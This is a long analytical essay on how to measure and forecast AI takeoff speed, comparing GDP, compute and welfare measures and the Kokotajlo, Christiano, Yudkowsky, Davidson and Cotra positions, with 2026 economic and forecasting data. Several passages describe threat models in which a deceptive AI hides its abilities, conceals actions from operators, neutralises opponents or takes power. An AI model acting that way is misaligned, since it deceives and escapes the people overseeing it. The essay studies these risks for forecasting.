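Computing capacity more closely tracks how much thinking machines can do. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI computing capacity rose from the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 10.7 million in 2025. They warn that counting operations probably understates the improvement in chips, because newer ones also have more memory and faster connections. Computing capacity also leaves out better software, and it would miss an industrial boom that used the same chips to run more factories.

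Korinek and McKelvey's estimates make it possible to compare several measures of one industry in one year:

| Measure of the American AI industry | Growth in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs | 102% | 12 months |
| AI GDP in money terms | 145% | 9 months |
| Computing capacity | 214% | 7 months |
| Quality-adjusted AI GDP | 2,658% | 2.5 months |

Each dollar of electricity ran about 55% more computing than a year earlier, which explains the gap between electricity and computing. Better software explains most of the gap between computing and quality-adjusted output. All four figures are correct, but the longest doubling time is nearly five times the shortest.

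### Measuring welfare from the price of risk

Trammell and Jones propose an index that measures how well off people are without using real GDP. It uses the value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists infer from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to reduce a small risk of death. The US Department of Transportation uses a VSL of $13.7 million, which implies that a typical person would pay $137 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying.

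Someone who dies loses the wellbeing they expected from the rest of their life, *W*. Dividing *W* by the value of an extra dollar of spending, *U*′, converts it into money:

VSL = *W* / *U*′, so *W* = VSL × *U*′

Nobody can observe *U*′ directly, but interest rates show how fast it changes. People who can earn interest at a rate *i* will save until an extra dollar is worth less to them in the future by just enough to cancel out the gain from waiting. If they discount future wellbeing at a rate ρ, the value of a dollar grows at ρ − *i*, which is usually negative. Therefore:

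growth in lifetime wellbeing = growth in VSL + ρ − *i*

The American value of a statistical life (VSL) grew by 6.0% a year between 1940 and 2024. With ρ at 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, lifetime wellbeing grew by 2.3% a year, or almost sevenfold in total. Another version, in which the VSL rises in proportion to income, gives a fivefold increase. Under the usual method, which assumes a fixed relationship between consumption and wellbeing, wellbeing only about doubled. The new index needs no adjustment for inflation, and it includes the benefits of new goods, cleaner air and anything else that makes people value staying alive more.

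The estimate is also fragile, because raising the interest rate by one percentage point lowers growth in wellbeing by one point every year. Trammell and Jones note that with an interest rate four points above that on Treasury bills, lifetime wellbeing would have fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in the main estimate, it has fallen by 0.5% a year since 1980, which is hard to believe. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell lists other possible reasons for the large gains he finds between 1940 and 1980. For example, people may have become more afraid of death because fewer of them believed in heaven, or they may have started to overestimate the dangers of certain jobs.

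High-level machine intelligence would make the index harder to calculate. Many VSL estimates come from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, and there may be no such jobs once machines do the work. Economists could base estimates on other choices, such as spending on safer cars, but they would have to link these to the job-based estimates. The index also covers only the people whose choices go into it, so a vast machine economy that left them no better or worse off wouldn't change the index.

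### Is one rough number enough?

| Measure | What it measures | Question it answers | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy use | Energy consumed per year | How fast is civilisation using up physical resources? | Greater efficiency looks like stagnation, and waste looks like growth |
| Robots or physical capital | The stock of productive machines | How fast is industry multiplying? | A count ignores quality, and a total value needs prices |
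| Computing capacity | Operations that chips can perform | How much machine thinking is possible? | It omits better software and most physical production |
| Trammell and Jones's index | Lifetime wellbeing, inferred from the VSL and interest rates | How much better off are people? | Small errors in interest rates compound, and machines are left out |
| Real GDP | Goods and services, weighted by spending | How fast does the world seem to be changing? | Spending may not match attention, and the order of events affects the total |

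The last row is Trammell's tentative suggestion that real GDP growth might show how quickly life feels like it is changing, if people spend money roughly in proportion to the attention they give things. Free products are an exception. Coyle and Poquiz cite 2025 estimates that OpenAI had about 400 million weekly users but only 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service.

Trammell expects no general-purpose replacement for GDP, because different questions about the "speed of the future" have only loosely related answers. Coyle and Poquiz likewise argue that no single measure will reveal the whole transformation. They point out that during the Industrial Revolution, tables of inputs and outputs would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the rise of the factory. Hulten and Nakamura similarly distinguish the size of the economy from the true extent of economic progress,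 and would measure each separately.

The case for using a single number is that forecasts of takeoff speed differ from one another by far more than most measures of output do. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* aims only for a ballpark estimate. A doubling time of 23 years is about 1,200 times as long as one of a week, so a fivefold disagreement between measures, like the one in the AI industry, is tolerable. It would blur the difference between three months and a year, but not the difference between weeks and decades.

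This defence works better for physical measures than for real GDP. In Trammell's *Canterbury Tales* model, the output of each good accelerates until the good becomes free, yet GDP growth stays constant, so the error can be as large as the disagreement between forecasters. The defence also works better for an economy in which machines mainly build more machines. The stocks of robots, chips and power stations should then eventually grow at about the same rate, because each needs the others. Any weighted average of equal growth rates is that same rate, so the missing prices hardly matter. The measures would diverge most in a rich consumer society that kept inventing new things to buy, even though it would have all the households and market prices needed to calculate GDP.

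## Whether growth would speed up before the danger arrives

Even a perfect measure of output would give no warning of a disaster that happens before growth speeds up. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that AI could easily cause such a disaster. He focuses on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He expects this to be an extended period, which could be over long before anyone notices a takeover. If a company trains an AI that hides its real aims, the last good chance to stop it might pass on the day training finishes, or years earlier if weaker AI has already made a bad outcome hard to avoid.

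Kokotajlo was mainly criticising Christiano's test of whether economic output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one. His objection applies even more to the mature growth rate, which nobody can measure until high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has spread through the economy. However, the 2021 project uses growth to estimate other things, such as how likely one AI project is to overpower the rest, and doesn't offer its definition as a warning.

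### Two effects of one cause

Kokotajlo doubts that fusion power, space mining or anything else besides AI will greatly speed up growth in the next twenty years. Faster growth would therefore be an effect of AI's abilities, as would a point of no return caused by AI. But the two may require different abilities and take different amounts of time to follow once those abilities exist. He compares using GDP trends to predict AI with using global temperature trends to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

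The amount of warning that growth gives can be written as:

warning = (date of dangerous AI + time it needs to act) − (date of growth-raising AI + time it takes to spread)

In the invented examples below, AI that could speed up growth first exists in year 0.

| Time to spread through the economy | Dangerous AI first exists | Time it needs to act | Warning from growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Year 3 | 6 months | None: growth speeds up 18 months too late |
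| 1 year | Year 3 | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | Year 0 | 6 months | None: growth speeds up 6 months too late |

Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that faster growth and the point of no return will come at about the same time. That is fair to people who use growth to date the danger. But growth can be a useful warning without being closely linked to the danger, and Christiano only needs to show that faster growth comes first. Kokotajlo didn't claim to have ruled that out, and in 2020 he called Christiano's scenarios plausible. In a later review of his own essay, though, he wrote that the point of no return would probably come first.

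### How the danger could come first

In some of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI takes power. The skills needed for politics or war might be easier to develop than those needed to speed up the whole world economy. AI with those skills might also be useful at a much higher price. To replace millions of workers, AI has to be cheaper than they are, but a single AI that costs $1 million a day to run could be the power behind a political faction. A large company or a government could afford the $365 million a year.

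Taking power might also be quicker than speeding up the economy, which requires companies to design new products, test them, build factories and compete with established firms. Hernán Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. Kokotajlo accepts that wars often last longer, but he thinks politics can move even faster than war.

An AI might not need to take power. If waiting works in its favour, it only has to neutralise the people who might stop it. In 2020 Kokotajlo described them as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who write blog posts. If the method meant to make the AI safe had failed, the AI could support the many respected people who believed the method had worked. Competition between dangerous AIs might not protect humans, since European empires conquered much of the world while fighting one another.

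In other scenarios, people do most of the damage or faster growth simply doesn't happen in time:

- A company or government that dismisses the risks uses AI to win the argument about them.
- AI persuasion tools damage public reasoning so badly that solving the problem becomes far harder.
- Somebody uses new technology to cause a global catastrophe. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of actors could already do this, while none could speed up world growth.
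- Rival superpowers keep their best AI to themselves, so it never reaches the market.
- Research tools improve so fast that by the time one generation has raised growth above 3%, a later one has already produced something dangerous.

Kokotajlo also argues that growth is a poor guide whether or not AI's important skills arrive together. If they do, AI may quickly go from doing nothing important to doing everything cheaply, and the point of no return would come slightly before growth speeds up. If they arrive at different times, the dangerous skills could come before or after the ones that raise growth.

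He points out that the long list makes it more likely that at least one scenario is right. But there are also many ways for growth to come first. For example, companies could spend years automating offices, call centres and warehouses with AI that couldn't deceive anyone for long. The scenarios show that growth is an unreliable warning, but they are much weaker evidence that the danger will probably come first.

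### Conquest before the Industrial Revolution

Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a precedent for conquest coming before faster growth. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He thinks other societies had by then passed something like a point of no return. Yet world output still seemed to be on its ancient trend. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and growth didn't really take off until around 1850. Christiano had once described slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, so Kokotajlo concluded that even in a slow takeoff, conquest could happen before growth sped up.

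Christiano replied that growth was already unusual by 1700, especially in Europe. He used population figures, which he considered more reliable for individual countries than for the world:

| Population growth per year | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% was fast by the standards of the time. If world population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied by more than 4,000. The usual rough estimate is that it multiplied by about 50.

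Kokotajlo agreed that it is better to watch the most advanced countries than the world as a whole, since growth would probably speed up there first. But he pointed out that world output had also grown quickly in some earlier periods, such as the recovery from the disasters of the fourteenth century. In his view, an observer couldn't have been confident that a new era had begun until about 1700, when Europe's dominance was already secure. Christiano answered that growth from 1000 to 1500 was fast by historical standards, even with the disasters included.

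The output figures Kokotajlo cited partly support both of them. World output grew by about 0.10% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by about 0.27% between 1500 and 1700, so the growth rate nearly tripled well before the steam engine. But much of that acceleration came after Cortés, and growth in Spain, which conquered Mexico and Peru, hardly sped up before 1700.

Christiano then gave a modern equivalent of the history, in which American output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven. A cautious observer would accept that a new era had begun only at the end of the seven-year doubling, though events would already be getting strange during those seven years. Christiano said this wouldn't surprise him, and he wasn't sure that he and Kokotajlo really disagreed. Kokotajlo still thought a wider gap between growth and the point of no return was plausible, but he accepted that the precedent supported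 it less than he had thought.

### Product cycles and red tape

The two later discussed the essay in person. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, partly because AI products would be much faster to develop than earlier technologies. Companies could then deploy each generation of AI widely enough to speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived.

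This would shorten the time that growth-raising AI takes to spread. In the invented examples, cutting that time from five years to one gives two and a half years' warning instead of none. But AI might also shorten the time until dangerous AI arrives. If every interval in the first row of the table were ten times shorter, growth would still speed up about eight weeks too late, instead of 18 months. Christiano's argument therefore works only if product cycles shrink proportionally more than the gap between generations of AI.

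Yudkowsky expects no economic warning. In his 2021 debate with Christiano, he said that growth would probably stay at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He thinks world output tends to stay on its trend because regulation and slow institutions absorb most improvements in technology. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and the rest of the wait is for approval and bureaucracy, so an AI that designs one in an hour would make almost no difference. He expects this to continue until an AI is powerful enough to get around the institutions, and by then it would be too late.

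He also argues that dangerous behaviour could begin suddenly even if AI's abilities improve smoothly. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators would probably be caught if it acted against them, so it has good reason to wait until it can hide everything. A small improvement in concealment could therefore change its behaviour completely.

The vaccine example is convincing for medicine, housing and transport, but less so for software, which companies can usually adopt without permission. One large country with looser rules could also raise world growth by itself. Yudkowsky's argument also requires institutions that can keep nearly all of AI's benefits out of the economy but cannot stop a dangerous AI. This is possible because a company needs a licence to sell a drug but has often needed none to train an AI.

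### Five conditions instead of a growth rate

Kokotajlo would define a slower takeoff by how far five conditions hold in the "crucial period" before the first major point of no return that AI might cause:

- Smaller failures happen before catastrophic ones, so people can learn from them.
- AI systems are varied, rather than all being slightly adjusted copies of one model.
- Many more people are worried about the risks.
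- Many projects share in AI progress instead of a few being far ahead.
- The world is already strange, with many important changes happening fast.

He admits that this definition has no exact test. He would rather start with a relevant definition and do the hard work of making it precise than start with a precise one that misses what matters. He expects the conditions to correlate with Christiano's test, but not strongly, and gives an example of how they could disagree in each direction.

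In Kokotajlo's scenario of a slow takeoff with fast growth, companies need several years to deploy new technology widely enough to affect world output. Weaker AI is already very profitable, many smaller accidents have happened, many projects are competing and everyone is alarmed. A deceptive AI then neutralises its opponents long before the earlier inventions have spread. Soon afterwards, AI research speeds up enormously, and annual growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%. This takeoff is slow by Kokotajlo's conditions but not by Christiano's test.

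In his scenario of a fast takeoff with slow growth, a government partners with a leading technology company, requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI. The AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. At that price, a 2,000-hour working year would cost $20 million, so the world's annual output of roughly $100 trillion would pay for only five million such workers. The AI therefore has little effect on the economy until it gets cheaper or more capable, and output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This counts as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test, although the important events happened before growth changed.

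Kokotajlo's conditions are closer to what people worry about, but none of them measures how long the transition takes, so a one-year transition could count as slower than a ten-year one. The conditions may also be less useful to governments than he hopes, because more alarm about AI might not lead to better decisions about it. Yudkowsky pointed to Covid, when rich countries had an obvious emergency and still let regulators work at a leisurely pace.

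### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Tom Davidson distinguishes capability takeoff, the speed of AI progress, from impact takeoff, the speed of its consequences. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he considered measuring takeoff by the number of years economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 30%. This would be easy to check, but AI's abilities might grow explosively with little or delayed effect on GDP.

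He instead measured capability, by counting the years from when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could take over all of them. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that businesses would find it profitable to make the necessary changes and could finish within a year if they made this a priority. He started at 20% because a few successes, such as driverless cars, might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

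To estimate this time, Davidson combined computing power and better algorithms into one quantity, "effective compute". He guessed that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20% of them. In a simple calculation, human investment raises effective compute about tenfold every two years, so a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. A more detailed model gave 12 years without help from AI and five years once AI automated part of its own research. Over a wide range of assumptions, the median was about three years.

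These estimates are from 2023, when the AI market was worth between $10 billion and $100 billion a year. Davidson noted that his framework couldn't predict when AI would become superhuman at persuasion or deception. For many purposes the framework measured takeoff better than GDP did, but like GDP, it couldn't show when the point of no return would come.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that impact takeoff, in which businesses go from using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in over 95%, would take about ten years if AI does what people intend. New technologies normally spread slowly, threatened workers and firms would resist, and people would be cautious about handing over important decisions. AI companies might also keep their best systems for research, then release superhuman ones all at once.

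If AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its makers didn't intend, he expected the opposite order. Human decisions would limit AI's effects until the systems realised they could overpower people. AI's impact could then grow much faster than its abilities.

Davidson nevertheless thought that AI would probably have a substantial economic effect first. He gave only about a 15% chance that AI able to disempower humanity would arrive while AI was adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy. To add that much, AI would need to automate only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expected it to be able to do more than 60% of them before it could overpower everyone. Companies also train AI to be useful, while trying to prevent it from taking over.

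This is probably the best argument that economic effects will come first, but $3 trillion was only about 3% of world output, or one year of ordinary growth. Spread over three years, it would raise growth from 3% to 4%. Davidson estimates that automating even 20% of cognitive tasks would add about $10 trillion a year. If businesses took ten years to automate those tasks, growth would again rise by only about one percentage point. AI could therefore have a very large effect by business standards without producing growth that looked like a takeoff.

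### Growth if businesses used AI wherever it paid

Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI by economic growth but leaves out delays in adoption. It is AI that would make the economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. In the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she says growth rose about tenfold at the Industrial Revolution, from roughly 0.1% to 1% a year. With growth now at 2% to 3%, the threshold is 20% to 30%.

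The AI would count even if its owners never used it that way and the predicted growth didn't happen, for example because they used it to seek a military advantage instead. Her definition therefore allows for superpowers hoarding AI, regulation, and slow adoption. Kokotajlo called it much better than waiting for world output to double in a year.

Cotra's definition doesn't cover the AI that costs $10,000 an hour. Hardly anyone would find such a system profitable, so it wouldn't count as transformative even as it took control of a government. The definition also relies on a hypothetical growth rate that statisticians can't observe. To estimate it, economists would have to know which tasks the AI could do, at what price, and how the rest of the economy would adjust.

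One could change the definition of the mature growth rate in the same way, to the growth HLMI would cause if people used it wherever it was profitable. This would settle whether a technology that works but that few businesses have adopted counts as mature. But people would always have to estimate this rate from a model, whereas they could eventually look up the actual growth rate.

By 2022, Cotra had lowered her bar for transformative AI. She thought AI that was merely very good at programming might be enough to start the transformation, because it could speed up AI research. If a project needed ten more years of research to build an AI that could transform the economy, research going ten times faster would take one year. The most important early effects would then happen inside AI companies and barely show up in GDP.

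### AI progress and economic growth in late 2026

Economic growth remains ordinary. The International Monetary Fund forecasts world growth of 3.1% in 2026. In the United States, real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second, mainly because investment accelerated and government spending recovered, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Some of that investment presumably went into data centres. Building them adds to GDP whether or not the AI they run turns out to be useful, so that contribution is weak evidence that AI is making the economy more productive.

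Quarterly growth varies too much for one strong quarter to be evidence of takeoff. American growth was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). If quarterly growth typically varies by about two percentage points around its average, statisticians would need roughly four years of data to be reasonably sure that the average had risen by one point. They would notice growth of 30% almost immediately, but by then it might be too late for an early warning.

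Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a more direct sign of automation. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A single revision raised that figure from the first estimate of 3.6%. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.4%. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

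The same release reports that workers received 52.7% of the value of output, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. One would expect this if machines were replacing workers, but profits also rose sharply, and the share could have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI. Manufacturing productivity, however, fell by 0.1% over the year, so there is no sign yet of factories multiplying faster. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that economists and policymakers still expect AI spending to raise productivity significantly.

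AI progress has sped up much more. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI itself, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

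AI companies' revenue has also grown quickly. Forecasters with strong track records expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. They had reached $100 billion by July, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. That is a lot for two young companies, but no more than about 0.1% of world output.

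Speeding up one task doesn't necessarily raise output by as much. The software industry doesn't need new factories, but even if AI writes most of a program, people may still have to decide what to build, check the code and find customers. Any of these steps could limit output.

The contrast between Anthropic and the wider economy fits Davidson's prediction that AI's impact on AI research would keep pace with its abilities, while the rest of the economy would take longer to adopt it. He expected this because AI research is less regulated and companies have strong reasons to use their best systems on their own work. If this pattern continues, AI could go through several more generations before businesses have made full use of today's systems.

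The evidence refutes one argument that Kokotajlo criticised in 2020. Some people had told him that anyone who saw a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 should also see nearly a 50% chance of world growth reaching 8% by 2025. Growth in 2025 was 3.5%, yet AI has since improved faster than almost all the forecasters Todd reviewed expected. Ordinary growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is progressing slowly. Mismeasurement could hide part of AI's contribution, and Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) point out in *Measuring AI’s direct contribution to US GDP* that American statisticians have no product category for AI alone. But nothing suggests that mismeasurement is hiding growth of 8%.

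Whether growth will speed up before the point of no return is still open. Yudkowsky expected growth to look ordinary at this stage, and Christiano's view implies the same, because he predicted faster growth only once AI became much more powerful. Ordinary growth also fits the view of sceptics, who, as Cotra describes them in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, think AI may just keep growth at its usual 2% or so, as earlier technologies did. Cotra expects weaker AI to have already changed and accelerated the world by the time AI outperforms the best human experts at all computer-based work, probably in the early 2030s.

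Researchers can look for danger before AI's effects show up in GDP. Anthropic, for example, has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

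The economic warning that Christiano expects may still be several years away. If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled every year from July 2026, it would pass Davidson's $3 trillion in about August 2029. In the last year it would rise by about $2 trillion, roughly 2% of world output. Growth might then look unusual, provided the revenue came from new output rather than from money customers would otherwise have spent on wages or other software.

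## How the choice of definition sorts the positions on fast and slow takeoff

The 2021 definition puts Christiano and Yudkowsky on the same side of the debate about takeoff speed because both expect growth to look ordinary at this stage, although people usually put them on opposite sides. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* tabulates the public views of Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hanson and an unnamed sceptic. The first four rows below summarise that table, and the last two apply other definitions of takeoff speed to the same people.

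| | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden jump in ability around HLMI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Many comparably powerful AIs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Growth once HLMI matures | Hyperbolic | Hyperbolic | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
| Clock time | Hours to a few years | Probably years | Decades | Decades, if ever |
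| Christiano's test | Fast, if anyone measures it | Slow | Probably fast | No takeoff |

The project separates Yudkowsky from Christiano only with notes in brackets. Christiano expects complete doublings of about a year on the way to mature growth, while Yudkowsky expects no significant intermediate doublings. The notes describe this path, which the definition should leave out, so the mature growth rate can't capture the best-known disagreement about takeoff speed.

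The choice of definition affects how Hanson's position is classified more than anyone else's. When he debated Yudkowsky in 2008, he argued that AI would change the world gradually, through many inventions by many people over decades. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano has since taken over the gradualist side. Yet Hanson expects output to double in weeks to months, and growth in his 2004 illustration speeds up too abruptly to pass Christiano's test for slow takeoff.

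Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be explosive by ordinary standards. It requires growth averaging at least 18.9% a year for four years, and his own example of 50% is well above Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* calls 30% growth staggering and unprecedented, even for developing countries that are rapidly catching up. The sceptic's column can also include explosive growth, since an economy that doubles every two years grows by 41% a year.

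Yudkowsky's scenario, by contrast, may contain no measured boom. He expects regulation to hold growth down, and an AI that was hiding its abilities would contribute less to output than it could. In a scenario from Astral Codex Ten, an AI hides its abilities for a year, until it can build a weapon capable of destroying humanity. Once it used the weapon, nobody would be left to measure output. If output never doubles within a year, Barnett's classification counts this as "no takeoff", which puts the best-known advocate of fast takeoff in the same category as the sceptic.

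### How the odds change with the definition

Several people have put numbers on their views, sometimes under more than one definition. In the Metaculus figures below, every outcome other than a slow takeoff counts as fast.

| Who | When | Meaning of "fast" | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2018 | Fails the doubling test | 30% |
| Christiano | 2023 | Fails the doubling test | 40–50% |
| Christiano | 2023 | AI jumps past the intermediate stages | Under 10% |
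| Kokotajlo | 2021 | The intuitive sense | 70% |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | Fails the doubling test | About 85% |
| Metaculus | 2022 | Fails the doubling test | 31% |
| Metaculus | 2025 | Fails the doubling test | 43% |

Christiano raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, even though he thought a real jump was increasingly unlikely. By 2023 he thought that revenue from general AI was more than tripling each year, which is too fast to pass the doubling test in his simple model. But nearly all his probability of a fast takeoff was on worlds close to the boundary between fast and slow takeoff, so the increase doesn't mean that he was coming round to Yudkowsky's view.

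Kokotajlo's odds rose by 15 percentage points when he switched to the doubling test. He cited an argument by Rob Bensinger, who was explaining why Yudkowsky would put the chance of a slow takeoff far below 30%. For output to double over four years first, several things must all happen:

- AI that could double output must be possible without leading to superintelligence within four years.
- Developers must choose to build it.
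- Businesses must find ways to make large economic gains from it.
- Regulators must let them.

If each of the four had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 24%. But they are probably not independent. If AI improved gradually, developers would have more useful systems to build, and businesses and regulators would have more time to adapt, so multiplying the probabilities makes a slow takeoff look less likely than it is.

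A forecaster's odds on the doubling test also depend on when they expect superintelligence. One commenter made this point around the end of 2024, when AI progress was leading many people to expect superintelligence sooner. If superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker systems have little time to spread through the economy and double its output. Someone who moved their forecast for superintelligence from 2045 to 2030 might switch from slow to fast takeoff without changing their mind about how suddenly AI will improve. The mature growth rate doesn't have this problem, because it applies whenever HLMI arrives.

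### Smooth, sharp, short and long

In 2024, people on LessWrong argued about whether to drop the words "slow" and "fast". Some preferred "smooth" and "sharp", which describe the shape of the path. A commenter objected that a smooth takeoff can still be very short. Suppose superintelligence takes 10³⁴ calculations to train, and AI just capable enough to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³, about a third as many. A company that steadily trained larger systems might produce both within a year of each other, with no surprising jump.

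The commenter cared more about how much time people would have between the two systems. "Long takeoff" and "short takeoff" would describe this directly, but others thought they sounded too much like "long timelines" and "short timelines", the usual terms for how many years remain until advanced AI. Someone in 2000 who predicted a one-year takeoff starting in 2028 would have had long timelines but expected a short takeoff.

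Another commenter distinguished speed in calendar time from speed relative to people's ability to keep up. If people can learn from AI systems and use them to keep up, a change that would overwhelm today's institutions might seem manageable at the time. Christiano and Yudkowsky may disagree partly about how well people can do this, with Christiano the more optimistic.

These words describe a length of time or the shape of a path, so none of them describes the mature growth rate well. "High-growth" and "low-growth" would be clearer, and would stop readers from assuming that Hanson's economy must arrive suddenly because it grows quickly.

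### What economists and forecasters expect

Clearer definitions would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that definitions explain some of the differences between forecasts of advanced AI, but that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

The gap is especially wide for growth. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports forecasts that AI will add from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects many such forecasts. According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), almost all the economists in that collection expect AI to add less than 3% a year, while people who work in AI expect much more.

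Few of these forecasts are about mature growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They ask readers to think first about how rich the world will be. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, while one that grows by 16.6% a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30.

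Moll and Imas would count as expecting a fast takeoff if "takeoff" referred to AI's abilities, but by Christiano's test they would count as expecting no takeoff, at least until about 2040. They explicitly leave open what the economy might look like in 2080 or 2100, so someone could agree with everything they say and still expect Hanson's doubling time of weeks once HLMI has matured.

Some optimistic forecasts about AI also fall short of a takeoff. Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who says AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Output would then take five to seven years to double, which is neither a slow nor a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. So does the most extreme of the three scenarios in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15%. The Anthropic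 researcher Sholto Douglas goes much further and advises people to plan for economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year.

Moll has also bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if United States real GDP per person rises by at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, so they break even on average if the chance of winning is 20%. They may need a somewhat higher chance for the bet to be worthwhile, because an extra $240,000 would probably matter less to them in a country getting rich that quickly. The bet's threshold for "explosive" growth is lower than the average growth Christiano requires for a "slow" takeoff.

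The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* comes closer to asking about growth after HLMI matures. It surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. In its "rapid" scenario for 2030, AI outperforms all software engineers and runs businesses as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots do every task in automated factories. This is at least close to HLMI, with physical work added. The economists gave the scenario a 14% chance.

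Even when asked to assume that AI becomes this capable, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by only 3.5% a year in 2050, some 20 years later. At that rate, output doubles about every 20 years. The economists' 80% range ran from 1% to 7%, and even 7% is far slower than the 2021 project's starting estimate from history. Their reasons for not expecting faster growth included slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, ageing populations, and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy. A few respondents who expected high growth questioned whether American GDP would still be a relevant measure or the United States would still exist.

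The survey also casts doubt on a common explanation for the gap between economists and AI researchers. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) attribute the gap largely to AI researchers expecting artificial general intelligence and most economists not expecting it. That may be true of published forecasts, some of which consider only recent models. But in the working paper on the survey, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) find that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. The 2021 project models that effect only roughly, by its own account.

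More discussion has not resolved the disagreement. In a 2022 tournament described by Asterisk, 89 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records) and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. Participants could earn rewards for explaining their reasoning and for predicting the other group's answers. The superforecasters' median still fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the AI experts' stayed at 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours studying the other side's arguments, and their forecasts did not converge either.

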